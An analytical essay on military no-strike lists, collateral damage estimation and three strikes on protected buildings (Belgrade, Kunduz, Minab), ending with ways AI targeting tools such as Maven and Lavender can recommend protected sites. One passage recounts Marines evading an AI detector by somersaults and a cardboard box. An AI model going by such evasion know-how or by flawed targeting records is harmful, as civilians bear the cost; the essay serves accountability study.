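The distance runs from the aimpoint to the nearest edge of the protected outline. The target error covers mistakes in the target's recorded position and in the weapon's delivery. The site error covers mistakes in the outline's position.

In an invented example, a school's outline begins 60 m from the aimpoint. The effect radius is 40 m, the target error is 10 m and the site error is 15 m, which add up to 65 m, so the rule flags the school. If staff leave out the site error, the total falls to 50 m and the rule doesn't flag it. But the school's real edge could be only 45 m from the aimpoint, and a weapon that landed 10 m off in that direction would explode 35 m from the school, within the effect radius.

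Adding the errors together assumes that both are at their largest and in the same direction. A common alternative for independent errors is the root sum square, the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is √(10² + 15²), or about 18 m. The total becomes 58 m, just too short to flag the school. Straight addition flags more places that would have been safe, while the root sum square leaves a small chance of missing one that isn't. Since a flag only leads to a closer look, straight addition seems worth the extra work. But both methods miss the school if its record has no outline and staff measure to its middle instead. If that point is 25 m inside the fence, the measured distance becomes 85 m.

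In the American method, analysts look up a single figure, the collateral effects radius, which already combines the weapon's effects with delivery error and error in the target's position. They draw it around the aimpoint, or around the target's whole outline if they don't yet know the aimpoints, and look for protected places inside that hazard area. The tables round the radius up for caution. However, the method as the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it has no separate allowance for error in the protected site's position, and a place exactly at the radius counts as outside. Instead, the instruction requires, at an earlier stage, that the positions of no-strike entities be as accurate as those of targets. A check that relied on the list alone would still miss a hospital listed with city-centre coordinates.

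For a moving vehicle, analysts can draw the radius around each protected site near the likely route instead of around the vehicle. The estimate is low if they are reasonably confident that the vehicle will be outside all those zones when the weapon goes off.

### Five questions and five levels

If there is a protected place inside the hazard area, analysts carry on with collateral damage estimation. In its simplest form, the method is five questions that staff must answer before any attack:

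1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there protected places, civilians or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still achieve the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

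In the Joint Staff's 2009 slides, the question about identification was "Can I PID the object I want to affect?", where PID means positive identification. In the 2015 version, the question is whether identification "has been established", because the job belongs mainly to people other than the analyst. An analyst must stop if nobody has identified the target but isn't expected to repeat the work. This avoids duplication, but a misidentification made with confidence can pass through the rest of the procedure. In a footnote to this question, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification, which care over distances and weapons can't correct.

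Analysts then work through up to five levels, and can usually stop at the first one that gives a "low" result. At Level 1, they confirm that the target is valid and search the widest area, using a single radius large enough for almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory. If they find nothing protected and no special hazard, the commander can choose almost any of those weapons. Otherwise, they consider guided weapons as a class at Level 2, and particular weapons and settings at Level 3. Level 4 adds restrictions meant to limit damage to nearby buildings. The hazard area shrinks as the restrictions increase. At Level 5, analysts estimate casualties. They must also do this for every dual-use target.

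A low result still allows some risk. At Levels 1 to 3, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the threshold at less than a 10 per cent probability of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. French doctrine leaves the figure to the defence staff and gives 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent as examples. A clinic could therefore be inside the hazard area under one policy and outside it under another. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' doctrine centre, describes the French method as fully interoperable with those of the United States and NATO. It also assigns each level to a rank of decision-maker, with more senior people deciding on higher risks, and states that the estimate neither authorises nor prohibits an attack.

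According to the Joint Staff, the casualty estimate is the product of the affected area, the density of people in it and a casualty factor. In an invented example, an attack would affect 400 square metres of a school that has 5 people per 100 square metres during the day, and the casualty factor is 0.5. The estimate is 4 × 5 × 0.5, or 10 casualties. At night, when nobody is inside, it is zero. If the database wrongly lists the school as a storehouse with one person per 200 square metres, the daytime estimate drops to 1. If staff mistake the school for part of a barracks, they may not count its pupils at all.

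The method also doesn't account for weapon malfunctions, people whose presence nobody could predict, or secondary explosions. In March 2017, a US strike on two snipers in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians. The Pentagon said the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State, and the officer who approved the strike had not known that the civilians were there, Defense Daily reported.

### Casualty thresholds and referral to higher authority

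For years, American commanders also used a number that became known as the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. If the estimated civilian casualties from a strike exceeded it, they had to ask a higher authority for permission. The cutoff determined who could approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. With a cutoff of ten, an attack expected to kill two civilians for a trivial gain could still be disproportionate, and an attack expected to kill more than ten could be lawful if the military advantage was great enough.

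Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, told Defense Daily that the practice grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove who the four people around Omar were. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance, partly to prevent such disputes. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules were loosened at the end of 2016.

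How much protection referral gave is uncertain. Gersten recalled that when he asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for authority to exceed the limit, Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and it doesn't cover strikes that commanders didn't propose because of the limit. But if other requests were handled the same way, referring them to the senior commander added little independent review.

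The Pentagon stopped using the cutoffs in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine, saying it had not found them "either effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that they had at least forced commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a cutoff of zero went far beyond the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

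Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that the United States didn't compare predicted deaths with actual deaths, so nobody knew whether the predictions were accurate. When he worked on targeting in Iraq in 2003, his team used old census figures. The Pentagon said it was generally impractical to produce statistics isolating the effect of one tool. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the think tank CNA, strongly disagreed, saying that predicted and actual harm did differ and that the Pentagon needed such statistics to calibrate its tools.

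Garlasco's criticism is persuasive, but removing the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. Commanders still use the same kind of estimate when they judge proportionality, and they no longer have to consult someone else when it exceeds a fixed number.

Targets could also be referred for reasons other than casualties. Under the 2015 instruction, a target with a low casualty estimate could still be "sensitive" if an attack might have serious political consequences, release toxic chemicals or affect a neighbouring country. According to the Joint Staff slides from 2009, sensitive targets needed approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense. The current instruction isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what has replaced the casualty cutoff as a trigger for referral.

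Referring a proposed target to a senior official helps more with a difficult judgement than with a factual error. If the file wrongly describes a school as a barracks, the official may have no better information than the staff who prepared it. The file may never reach the official if the estimated harm is low.

### How old the imagery may be

Analysts usually look for protected places on satellite or aerial imagery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the imagery behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander, or a formally designated representative, can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign that protected places in the area have changed. If an analyst can't produce an estimate with imagery less than 90 days old, the attack isn't automatically barred, but the commander must be told about the additional risk.

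The extension's weakness is that a lack of reported changes is reassuring only if somebody has been looking for them. If analysts haven't examined a small town for five months, a new clinic could have opened there without being reported.

Neither limit sets a standard for updating the database, so a target file can meet the imagery rule with a week-old photograph of a building and a nine-year-old description of it. The Pentagon's target-development software apparently warns users about old records. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that commanders set aside built-in alerts at the start of the war.

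Recent imagery is one of the best safeguards against gaps in the list. At Level 1, analysts should use it to look for protected places that aren't on the NSL, especially sensitive ones such as schools and hospitals. They can't ignore a building because it is small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a roofless shack. The Joint Staff slides also counted facilities of unknown function as no-strike objects, although the categories in the 2015 instruction don't include them. Software could enforce the same cautious default.

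Analysts also have to draw the target's outline and identify what each part is for, to avoid protected places inside military sites. At Northgate, this could reveal the unlisted school. But many schools look like office blocks from above, and an analyst who has been told that the whole compound is a barracks may concentrate on the buildings outside it.

### What a clean result means

A clean result means that staff found no matching entry, not that the place is military. The building might be a military depot, but it might also be a clinic that nobody has recorded, a school with the wrong category code, or an ordinary house of the kind that the list was never meant to include. Which mistakes get through depends on what is wrong with the records:

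| Situation | Identity check against the NSL | Proximity check against the NSL | Review of recent imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed hospital is also on a target list | Finds it if the records match | Finds it if its coordinates are right | May raise doubts about the target |
| A listed clinic stands beside the target | Correctly finds no match | Finds it if its coordinates are right | Shows the building |
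| An unlisted clinic stands beside the target | Finds no match | Misses it | Shows the building, but perhaps not its use |
| The target is an unlisted school | Misses it | Misses it | Helps only if someone questions what the target is |

The more complete the list is, the more staff can rely on a clean result. Suppose that 1,000 proposed targets include 20 protected places, and that the NSL contains 12 of them. The check removes those 12 and leaves 988 clean results, of which 8 are wrong. It reduces the share of protected places among the targets from 2 per cent to about 0.8 per cent.

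But the list probably performs worse than that on protected places that have been wrongly proposed as targets. A school often becomes a proposed target because the database describes it as something else, and the same faulty record can keep it off the NSL. If the list contains only 2 of the 20 protected places, 18 mistakes remain among 998 clean results. That is about 1.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before the check, so staff have learned almost nothing from it.

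A building's absence from the no-strike list can't overcome the presumption of civilian use that the Pentagon adopted in 2023. To overcome it, staff need evidence of what the building is used for now, which a search of the list can't provide.

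## Three strikes on protected buildings: Belgrade 1999, Kunduz 2015, Minab 2026

US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and a primary school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. In all three cases the weapons went where someone had aimed them, so more accurate weapons wouldn't have helped. The no-strike list had the embassy at an old address. The hospital was listed at the right address, but the aircrew that attacked it couldn't readily consult the list. No public account places the Minab school on the list, and the main US database still described the site as military.

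### Belgrade: the wrong building and an old address

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo. The CIA proposed striking the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which handled military procurement and was a lawful target. Officers had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but they needed coordinates for satellite-guided bombs.

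None of the three maps that an intelligence officer consulted showed the headquarters that was the intended target. Tenet (1999), the CIA's director, said in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that the officer instead used a technique that soldiers use to estimate the position of distant objects. Pickering (1999), the American envoy who explained the bombing to the Chinese government, described the steps in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*. The officer marked three buildings with known addresses on a street about a mile away, drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets. As a result, the officer mistook the Chinese embassy for the headquarters, which was about 300 metres away.

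The proposal went through three CIA meetings, and nobody explained or questioned the method at any of them. The target package carried no warning that the location was approximate, so military reviewers in Europe and Washington took the location as fact. Hamre (1999), the deputy defence secretary, told Congress in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that officers at the approval stage didn't normally ask how analysts had located a target. He thought they would have objected if the package had described the method.

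The no-strike check came next, and it missed the mistake because every database that listed the embassy still had its old address, some four miles from where it had moved in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book and a 1997 intelligence report, but nobody had copied it into a database. Tenet said the databases were "constructed to catalog targets not non-targets", and that updating them was often the first work cut when resources were tight.

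The review was also circular. European Command's staff compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database, where a mapping analyst had entered the same information. A match showed only that nobody had made a copying error. Pickering acknowledged that the target and no-strike databases "were not independently constructed", so the embassy's old address was in both. Suppose that each of two checks misses one wrong location in ten (an invented rate). If the checks are independent, one wrong location in a hundred gets past both, but as many as one in ten could if the second check relies on the same records as the first.

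An intelligence officer who wasn't part of the review came closest to preventing the strike. He heard about the nomination by chance and remembered that the headquarters was a block away from the proposed target. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he left for a training course without passing it on. He returned on 7 May and learned that the building was on that night's list. He called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Naples later said they had understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Five bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff.

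Beijing rejected the explanation, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called it "a little well, goofy". The House intelligence committee interviewed the officers on both ends of the telephone calls, and its chairman, Porter Goss, said the committee appeared to be dealing with "simple miscommunication". The people who checked the target all asked whether the procurement headquarters was worth bombing, but nobody with the authority to stop the strike asked whether this building was the headquarters.

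### Kunduz: a correct entry that the crew couldn't see

Unlike the embassy in Belgrade, the hospital in Kunduz was correctly listed in the US military's no-strike database. MSF, which ran the hospital as a trauma centre, had given the correct coordinates to several US officials. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms both points and adds that the aircrew "did not have ready access to this database during the strike".

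On the night of 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship was supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners in Kunduz, who wanted it to attack a building under Taliban control. The crew instead fired on a hospital about 400 metres away that roughly matched the target's description. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reports that the aircraft had come under missile fire earlier in its mission. Investigators found that nobody was shooting from the hospital when the attack began, and that it had no recognised medical emblem that the crew could readily see at night.

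Afterwards the military checked the coordinates of MSF's sites and similar facilities in Afghanistan, and began to load the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) presents this as a way to rely less on communications during a flight. The change was sensible but wouldn't necessarily have saved the hospital. The crew believed it was firing at the Taliban building, which wasn't protected, so a search for that building's coordinates would have found nothing. The check could have worked only if somebody had looked up where the guns were actually pointing.

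MSF's staff tried to stop the attack by calling US officials. By the military's account, the firing began at about 2:08 a.m., the calls began at about 2:19, and the special forces commander stopped the attack at about 2:38. So the aircraft kept firing for about 19 minutes after the first call, while messages passed through several levels of command and officials tried to work out who was shooting. The investigators judged the steps several people took in those minutes "inadequate". MSF maintains that the attack lasted more than an hour, Texas Public Radio (2016) reported.

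The military's investigation counted at least 30 dead. MSF (2016) puts the number at 42, including 14 of its staff, and said on the day the military released its report that many questions remained open. The military disciplined 16 people, according to *Centcom Commander*, a Pentagon news report (Garamone, 2016). The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but did not conclude that they had committed a war crime, a label that Central Command described as "typically reserved for intentional acts".

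He also approved a set of recommendations listed in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). They included a review after every strike on a building and, 14 years into the war in Afghanistan, a written targeting procedure that "explains the use of the No Strike List".

### Minab: what is known about the strike

The strike on Minab took place on 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and parents were hurrying to the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school to collect their children.

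The public evidence on Minab is much weaker than for Belgrade or Kunduz because the Pentagon hasn't published its investigation. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources are unnamed officials directly involved in the internal investigation, who said they could share only some of what they knew. They describe a series of missed opportunities, with no single decision behind the disaster. These officials are well placed to know what happened, but outsiders can't check their version against the documents or tell whether any of them has an interest in moving blame from one office to another.

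According to these officials, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The government hasn't said so publicly. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have fired the missile, although Iran has no Tomahawks. In July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds. A father waiting outside told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*) that he heard three or four large explosions, and a video from near the entrance shows at least four plumes of smoke. The higher counts may include strikes on other buildings, since another video appears to show a Tomahawk hitting a different building nearby.

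Counts of the dead vary more. Early reports in Iranian state media gave a total of 175 or more. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) relays the final figure of 156 that Minab's prosecutor gave in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of them, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. In July, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV still gave 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but it comes from a party to the war, and no source explains why it has three fewer children than Bloomberg's.

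### An old classification and a note from 2019

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Washington Post and experts it consulted used satellite images to date its separation from the base. Builders walled off the school in 2015 and added separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible by 2017. In 2022, new walls also separated a building that is now a clinic from the rest of the compound. Bloomberg concluded from its own analysis that the school was fully separated by 2017. An image from 2018 shows the school with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

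The school may still have had some affiliation with the Guard Corps navy, but that wouldn't have made it a target. The Article 52 test depends on what a building contributes to military action, and nobody has produced evidence that this one contributed anything. The school would also have been protected without its walls. Analysts should have listed it separately even if it had still shared a gate with the barracks, under the rule that a civilian place inside a base needs its own record.

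Yet the site remained in the main US database as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One person told the Post that the building was described as a factory, and another thought the intended target might have been an arms depot in the same area. These accounts conflict, so planners might have confused the school with a neighbouring site, as the CIA did in Belgrade, rather than mistaken the school itself for something military. But most later reporting points to an outdated classification. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from old data supplied by DIA.

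At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the main database, so the remarks never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises earlier reporting on this note and adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its record. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the one used for targeting.

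Someone familiar with the process told the Post that either Central Command's own intelligence staff or DIA was probably responsible for keeping that record current for Minab. The same person thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts. It is discouraging that the public still doesn't know which office was responsible, because an error that either office might have corrected is easy for both to leave alone.

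*The New York Times* reported, again as relayed by The Decoder, that the images used for the strike were seven years old. That is too old by any reasonable standard, but images from about 2019 should still have shown a school, because the walls, the entrances and the pitch were already there. Either the images were older than reported or too poor to show such details, or the people who looked at them had already decided what they were seeing. In the last case, a newer image might not have helped much unless somebody compared it with an older one and asked why the compound had changed.

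### From the database to the first-day list

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said this order left less time to finalise targets. Planners gave high priority to the Revolutionary Guard's naval arm, which can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. They entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into the Maven Smart System. The Los Angeles Times reported that the site "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets".

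Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked sites by importance during the planning, according to the Post's sources. But nobody has said publicly what score or rank Maven gave the Minab site, whether planners would have chosen it without Maven, or which of the system's AI components were involved. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the facility hadn't already been on a target list, since the United States had been preparing plans for a war with Iran for decades. Another source said that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, but did not know whether the school was among them.

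The officials did say that Maven shortened the work of listing proposed targets and assessing how they fitted an operation's aims. Staff had once taken hours to do this, but before the attack on Iran they did much of it in several minutes.

The pace of the attack may not fully explain the error. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but planners knew about most first-day targets in advance and could check them beforehand. If each check took an hour, a figure invented for illustration, 42 people on 12-hour shifts could check all 1,000 targets in two days. That seems possible for a command preparing a major war.

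A shortage of qualified people may be the better explanation. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, has described targeting as a career field that declined during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The Decoder also reports that vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a target, is formally optional. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether this review included vetting.

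According to the officials in Bloomberg's account, some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on potential targets. The reporters couldn't establish why they expected this. A user might suppose that a system that combines more than 150 data inputs also compares them with one another. A reviewer who believes that has a reason to treat the absence of a warning as a good sign.

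CNN's reporting differs somewhat from the account in which staff waited for a warning that never came. Its sources said that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays the officials' claim that commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision led directly to the strike on the school.

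Both versions could be true. The alerts CNN describes may have appeared in the software analysts use to develop targets, while other staff saw the same sites in Maven without the alerts. Or senior officers may have known about a general problem with old records that their subordinates hadn't heard of. Responsibility depends heavily on whether a commander chose to dismiss a warning or a planner never saw one and may not have known there was a choice to make.

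### The dispute over AI's part

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article published less than three weeks after the strike, reported the view of former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that the compound was probably a deliberate target from a list the United States had built up over decades, and that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images if anything had seemed odd. The sources didn't know whether anyone did.

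Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than people can, and even an internet search would have turned up the school. That is plausible if operators have told the AI system to search the internet and compare the results with the database. But the argument has little bearing on a system that was given the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and was not instructed to check that classification.

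Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's disagree less than the headlines make it seem. Semafor's explain how a school came to be on a target list, and Bloomberg's add an account of why it stayed there. People created the false record years before Maven became central to American planning. But Bloomberg's officials were in a better position to know whether reliance on Maven made the error harder to catch. The Semafor article appeared before the investigators had described their findings, and its sources weren't said to be part of the investigation.

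Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but that people who use such tools often understand them differently from what the contract says. Software can therefore meet its contract's requirements and still leave users with a wrong idea of what it has checked. Palantir has since added a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind targets. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that the company had promised one before the strike.

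A third reading is that the military set the system up badly. In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that such platforms let planners choose which datasets to use, flag the age of data and prompt further checks. In her view, if someone fed the system outdated data, that was a failure of configuration and, in itself, a breach of the duty to take feasible precautions.

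The argument is attractive because it makes someone answerable for the mistake, namely whoever decides which data a targeting system receives and how old they may be. But it depends on a claim about Maven's functions that fits poorly with Palantir's denial and with Bloomberg's failure to find out why staff expected warnings. CNN's report of built-in alerts gives the claim some support, if those alerts were part of the same system. Bo herself writes conditionally. Based on early reporting in *The New York Times*, she also thinks that Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, was unlikely to be the main cause and that human error was the key factor. The two views are consistent because people configure the software.

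The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reached the harshest conclusion. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission said the United States had not taken every feasible step to check what the school was, and called this a failure that "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another American attack on the same day were war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

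The main legal question is what the people involved knew. After Kunduz, Central Command reserved the term "war crime" for intentional attacks on protected people and places. Human Rights Watch uses a wider test that includes recklessness, and Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness. On the wider test, CNN's claim about ignored warnings is the most damaging evidence, because an officer who knows that the records are unreliable and attacks anyway has accepted a risk. If staff honestly believed that Maven would have flagged a stale record, recklessness would be harder to prove against them, but that belief wouldn't satisfy the duty to verify the site.

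On present evidence, the old database record is the best-supported cause. Without it, Maven would have had no military site in Minab's schoolyard to recommend. The record could have led to the same strike even if staff had worked from a paper list. Maven seems to have added speed and given some staff the false sense that someone or something had already checked the target. How much that mattered depends on what reviewers would have done with more time, which only the investigators are likely to know.

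### The unpublished investigation

At least one of the military's reviews of the strike stalled. Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages of battle damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit its target and what it damaged. In the third stage, analysts, usually from DIA, study all the available intelligence about an attack. Commanders hadn't ordered this stage by early July, according to CNN sources cited in The Jerusalem Post, who called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One source said the third stage couldn't run at the same time as an independent investigation. Another said Central Command had "locked down" the findings, so that officers still planning strikes on Iran couldn't learn from them.

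A general from outside Central Command led the independent investigation, which began in March and submitted findings in April. Officials told Bloomberg that the final report had been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carries Bloomberg's story, adds that nobody had made a final decision on timing. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

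The House's annual defence bill contains a provision by Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, that would require the Pentagon to give the investigation's final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days don't start as long as the Pentagon says that the investigation is continuing, and the provision wouldn't require the Pentagon to publish the report. The Senate's draft includes language meant to compel the release of this report and of other investigations into civilian harm.

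Neither text is law. The House narrowly passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that negotiations on a final bill were still to come and their outcome was uncertain. The elections are over, but no news of the report's release had appeared by early December.

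### Which existing rule would have caught each error?

For Belgrade, a rule that already applied in 1999 might have prevented the strike. Hamre told Congress that several intelligence agencies were supposed to evaluate any target developed in Washington before it went forward for approval. Pickering said that after European Command submitted this one, it "mistakenly received no additional examination outside of the Defense Department". A wider review might also have failed, because every agency's database had the embassy at its old address. But more people would have seen the proposal, including some who had been to the embassy or knew where the procurement headquarters was. A requirement to state how analysts had located the building would have been more likely to prevent the strike, but Hamre proposed one only after the bombing.

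In Kunduz, the relevant rule required checking every target against the current no-strike list just before an attack. The list had a correct entry for the hospital. To catch the error, someone with access to the database would have had to ask the crew for the position it was aiming at and look that up, instead of the position of the building it was supposed to attack. Positive identification, the first of the five questions in collateral damage estimation, should have caught the same mistake without any list, since the crew had picked its target by a general resemblance.

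The school in Minab seems to have been on only one of the lists, in which case comparing them could not have saved it, but several other rules could have. The earliest was the change request for a faulty database record, and one request in 2019 might have been enough. It isn't publicly known whether the analyst sent a request that led to no change or only left remarks in the separate tool.

The next safeguard was the age limit on target intelligence, though Central Command's figure isn't public. A new review would also have had to be better than the earlier ones, which left the old classification in place.

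The imagery rule is the strongest candidate. Seven-year-old pictures would have been about 28 times as old as the basic 90-day limit in the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction allowed. That limit wasn't an absolute bar, but under the same instruction analysts were to search recent pictures for unlisted schools, and this school had a football pitch, painted walls and its own entrance. If those signs left any doubt, the Pentagon's 2023 presumption of civilian use should have settled it in the school's favour.

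## How an AI system can recommend a prohibited target

In Minab, planners entered a school into their targeting software under an old military description. That is only one of the ways in which an AI system can come to recommend a protected place. This section covers six, each with an invented example here:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| A wrong record | The database still lists a school as a barracks |
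| A misclassification | Software labels an ambulance as an army truck |
| A wrong link | Software attaches a report about a depot to the clinic next door |
| A wrong objective | High military value outweighs a real chance that the site is a hospital |
| A missing rule | The order to spare a district is in an annex that nobody loaded |
| A language-model error | A summary omits the sentence that says a building is now a clinic |

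Fixing one of these faults may not fix another. A newer photograph could show that the barracks record is out of date, but it wouldn't change a score that lets military value outweigh protection.

### A wrong record passed on unchanged

Software that ranks targets can take a site's function from a database and calculate how much an attack would help the commander. If the database wrongly lists a school as a naval barracks, the software scores the school as a barracks. A high score then means that the attack would be useful if the record is correct, but a hurried user could easily take it as confirmation of the record.

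Combining sources can make a false record look better supported than it is, as in the circular review before the Belgrade bombing. A screen might show a database entry, a planning document and an intelligence summary that all call a building a barracks, even though the people who wrote the document and the summary copied that label from the database.

Minab is the best-documented case of a stale record in a system with AI components. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former DIA target analyst's account from a Sky documentary. He said that the agency required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that some facility records went years without review. By his account, analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran,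 and their leaders accepted this despite repeated warnings. This is one former employee's account, though it fits what is known about the Minab record.

Outdated records accumulate even when few sites change use each year. If one military site in a thousand became civilian each year (a hypothetical rate), about 0.5 per cent of records would be wrong after five years without review, and about 1 per cent after ten.

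Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turned the faulty intelligence behind the Minab strike into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to check it, though AI did not necessarily create that intelligence. The effect on checking is hard to measure without the Pentagon's findings.

### A misread image or pattern of behaviour

An image-recognition model learns from labelled pictures and then estimates which label best fits a new one. It tends to do worse when the new picture differs from its training pictures, for instance because of snow, camouflage or an unusual angle.

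In February 2024, Bloomberg reported the best-known accuracy figures for Maven. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures cover one task and earlier software, so they are a poor guide to how Maven performed in Iran two years later. They also measure how many tanks the software recognised. For civilians, the more important measure is how often it labels a bus or a tractor as a tank, which a model could do often even if it found every tank.

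People can also fool a recognition model without much effort. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system trained to detect Marines. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. Missed detections like these would endanger civilians if staff used similar software to check whether a courtyard was empty before an attack.

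Recognising an object is easier than working out what somebody is doing with it. In August 2021, a US strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after operators read ambiguous behaviour as evidence of a lawful target. People made that mistake, but a model trained on uncorrected judgements of this kind would learn to repeat it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly predicts that Israeli systems will reproduce the biases of the people who built and trained them.

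### What Lavender's reported error rate means

Lavender is the main reported example of AI that classifies people. Fortune (2024), citing Israeli intelligence sources, reported that developers trained it to recognise the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It matches people against those characteristics, which innocent people can share. A police officer, a relative or a rescue worker may call the same numbers and visit the same places as a fighter.

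According to sources cited by Ynetnews, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and concluded that the system was 90 per cent accurate. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites April 2024 reports by The Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972 that gave an error rate of 10 per cent and counted 37,000 potential targets. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

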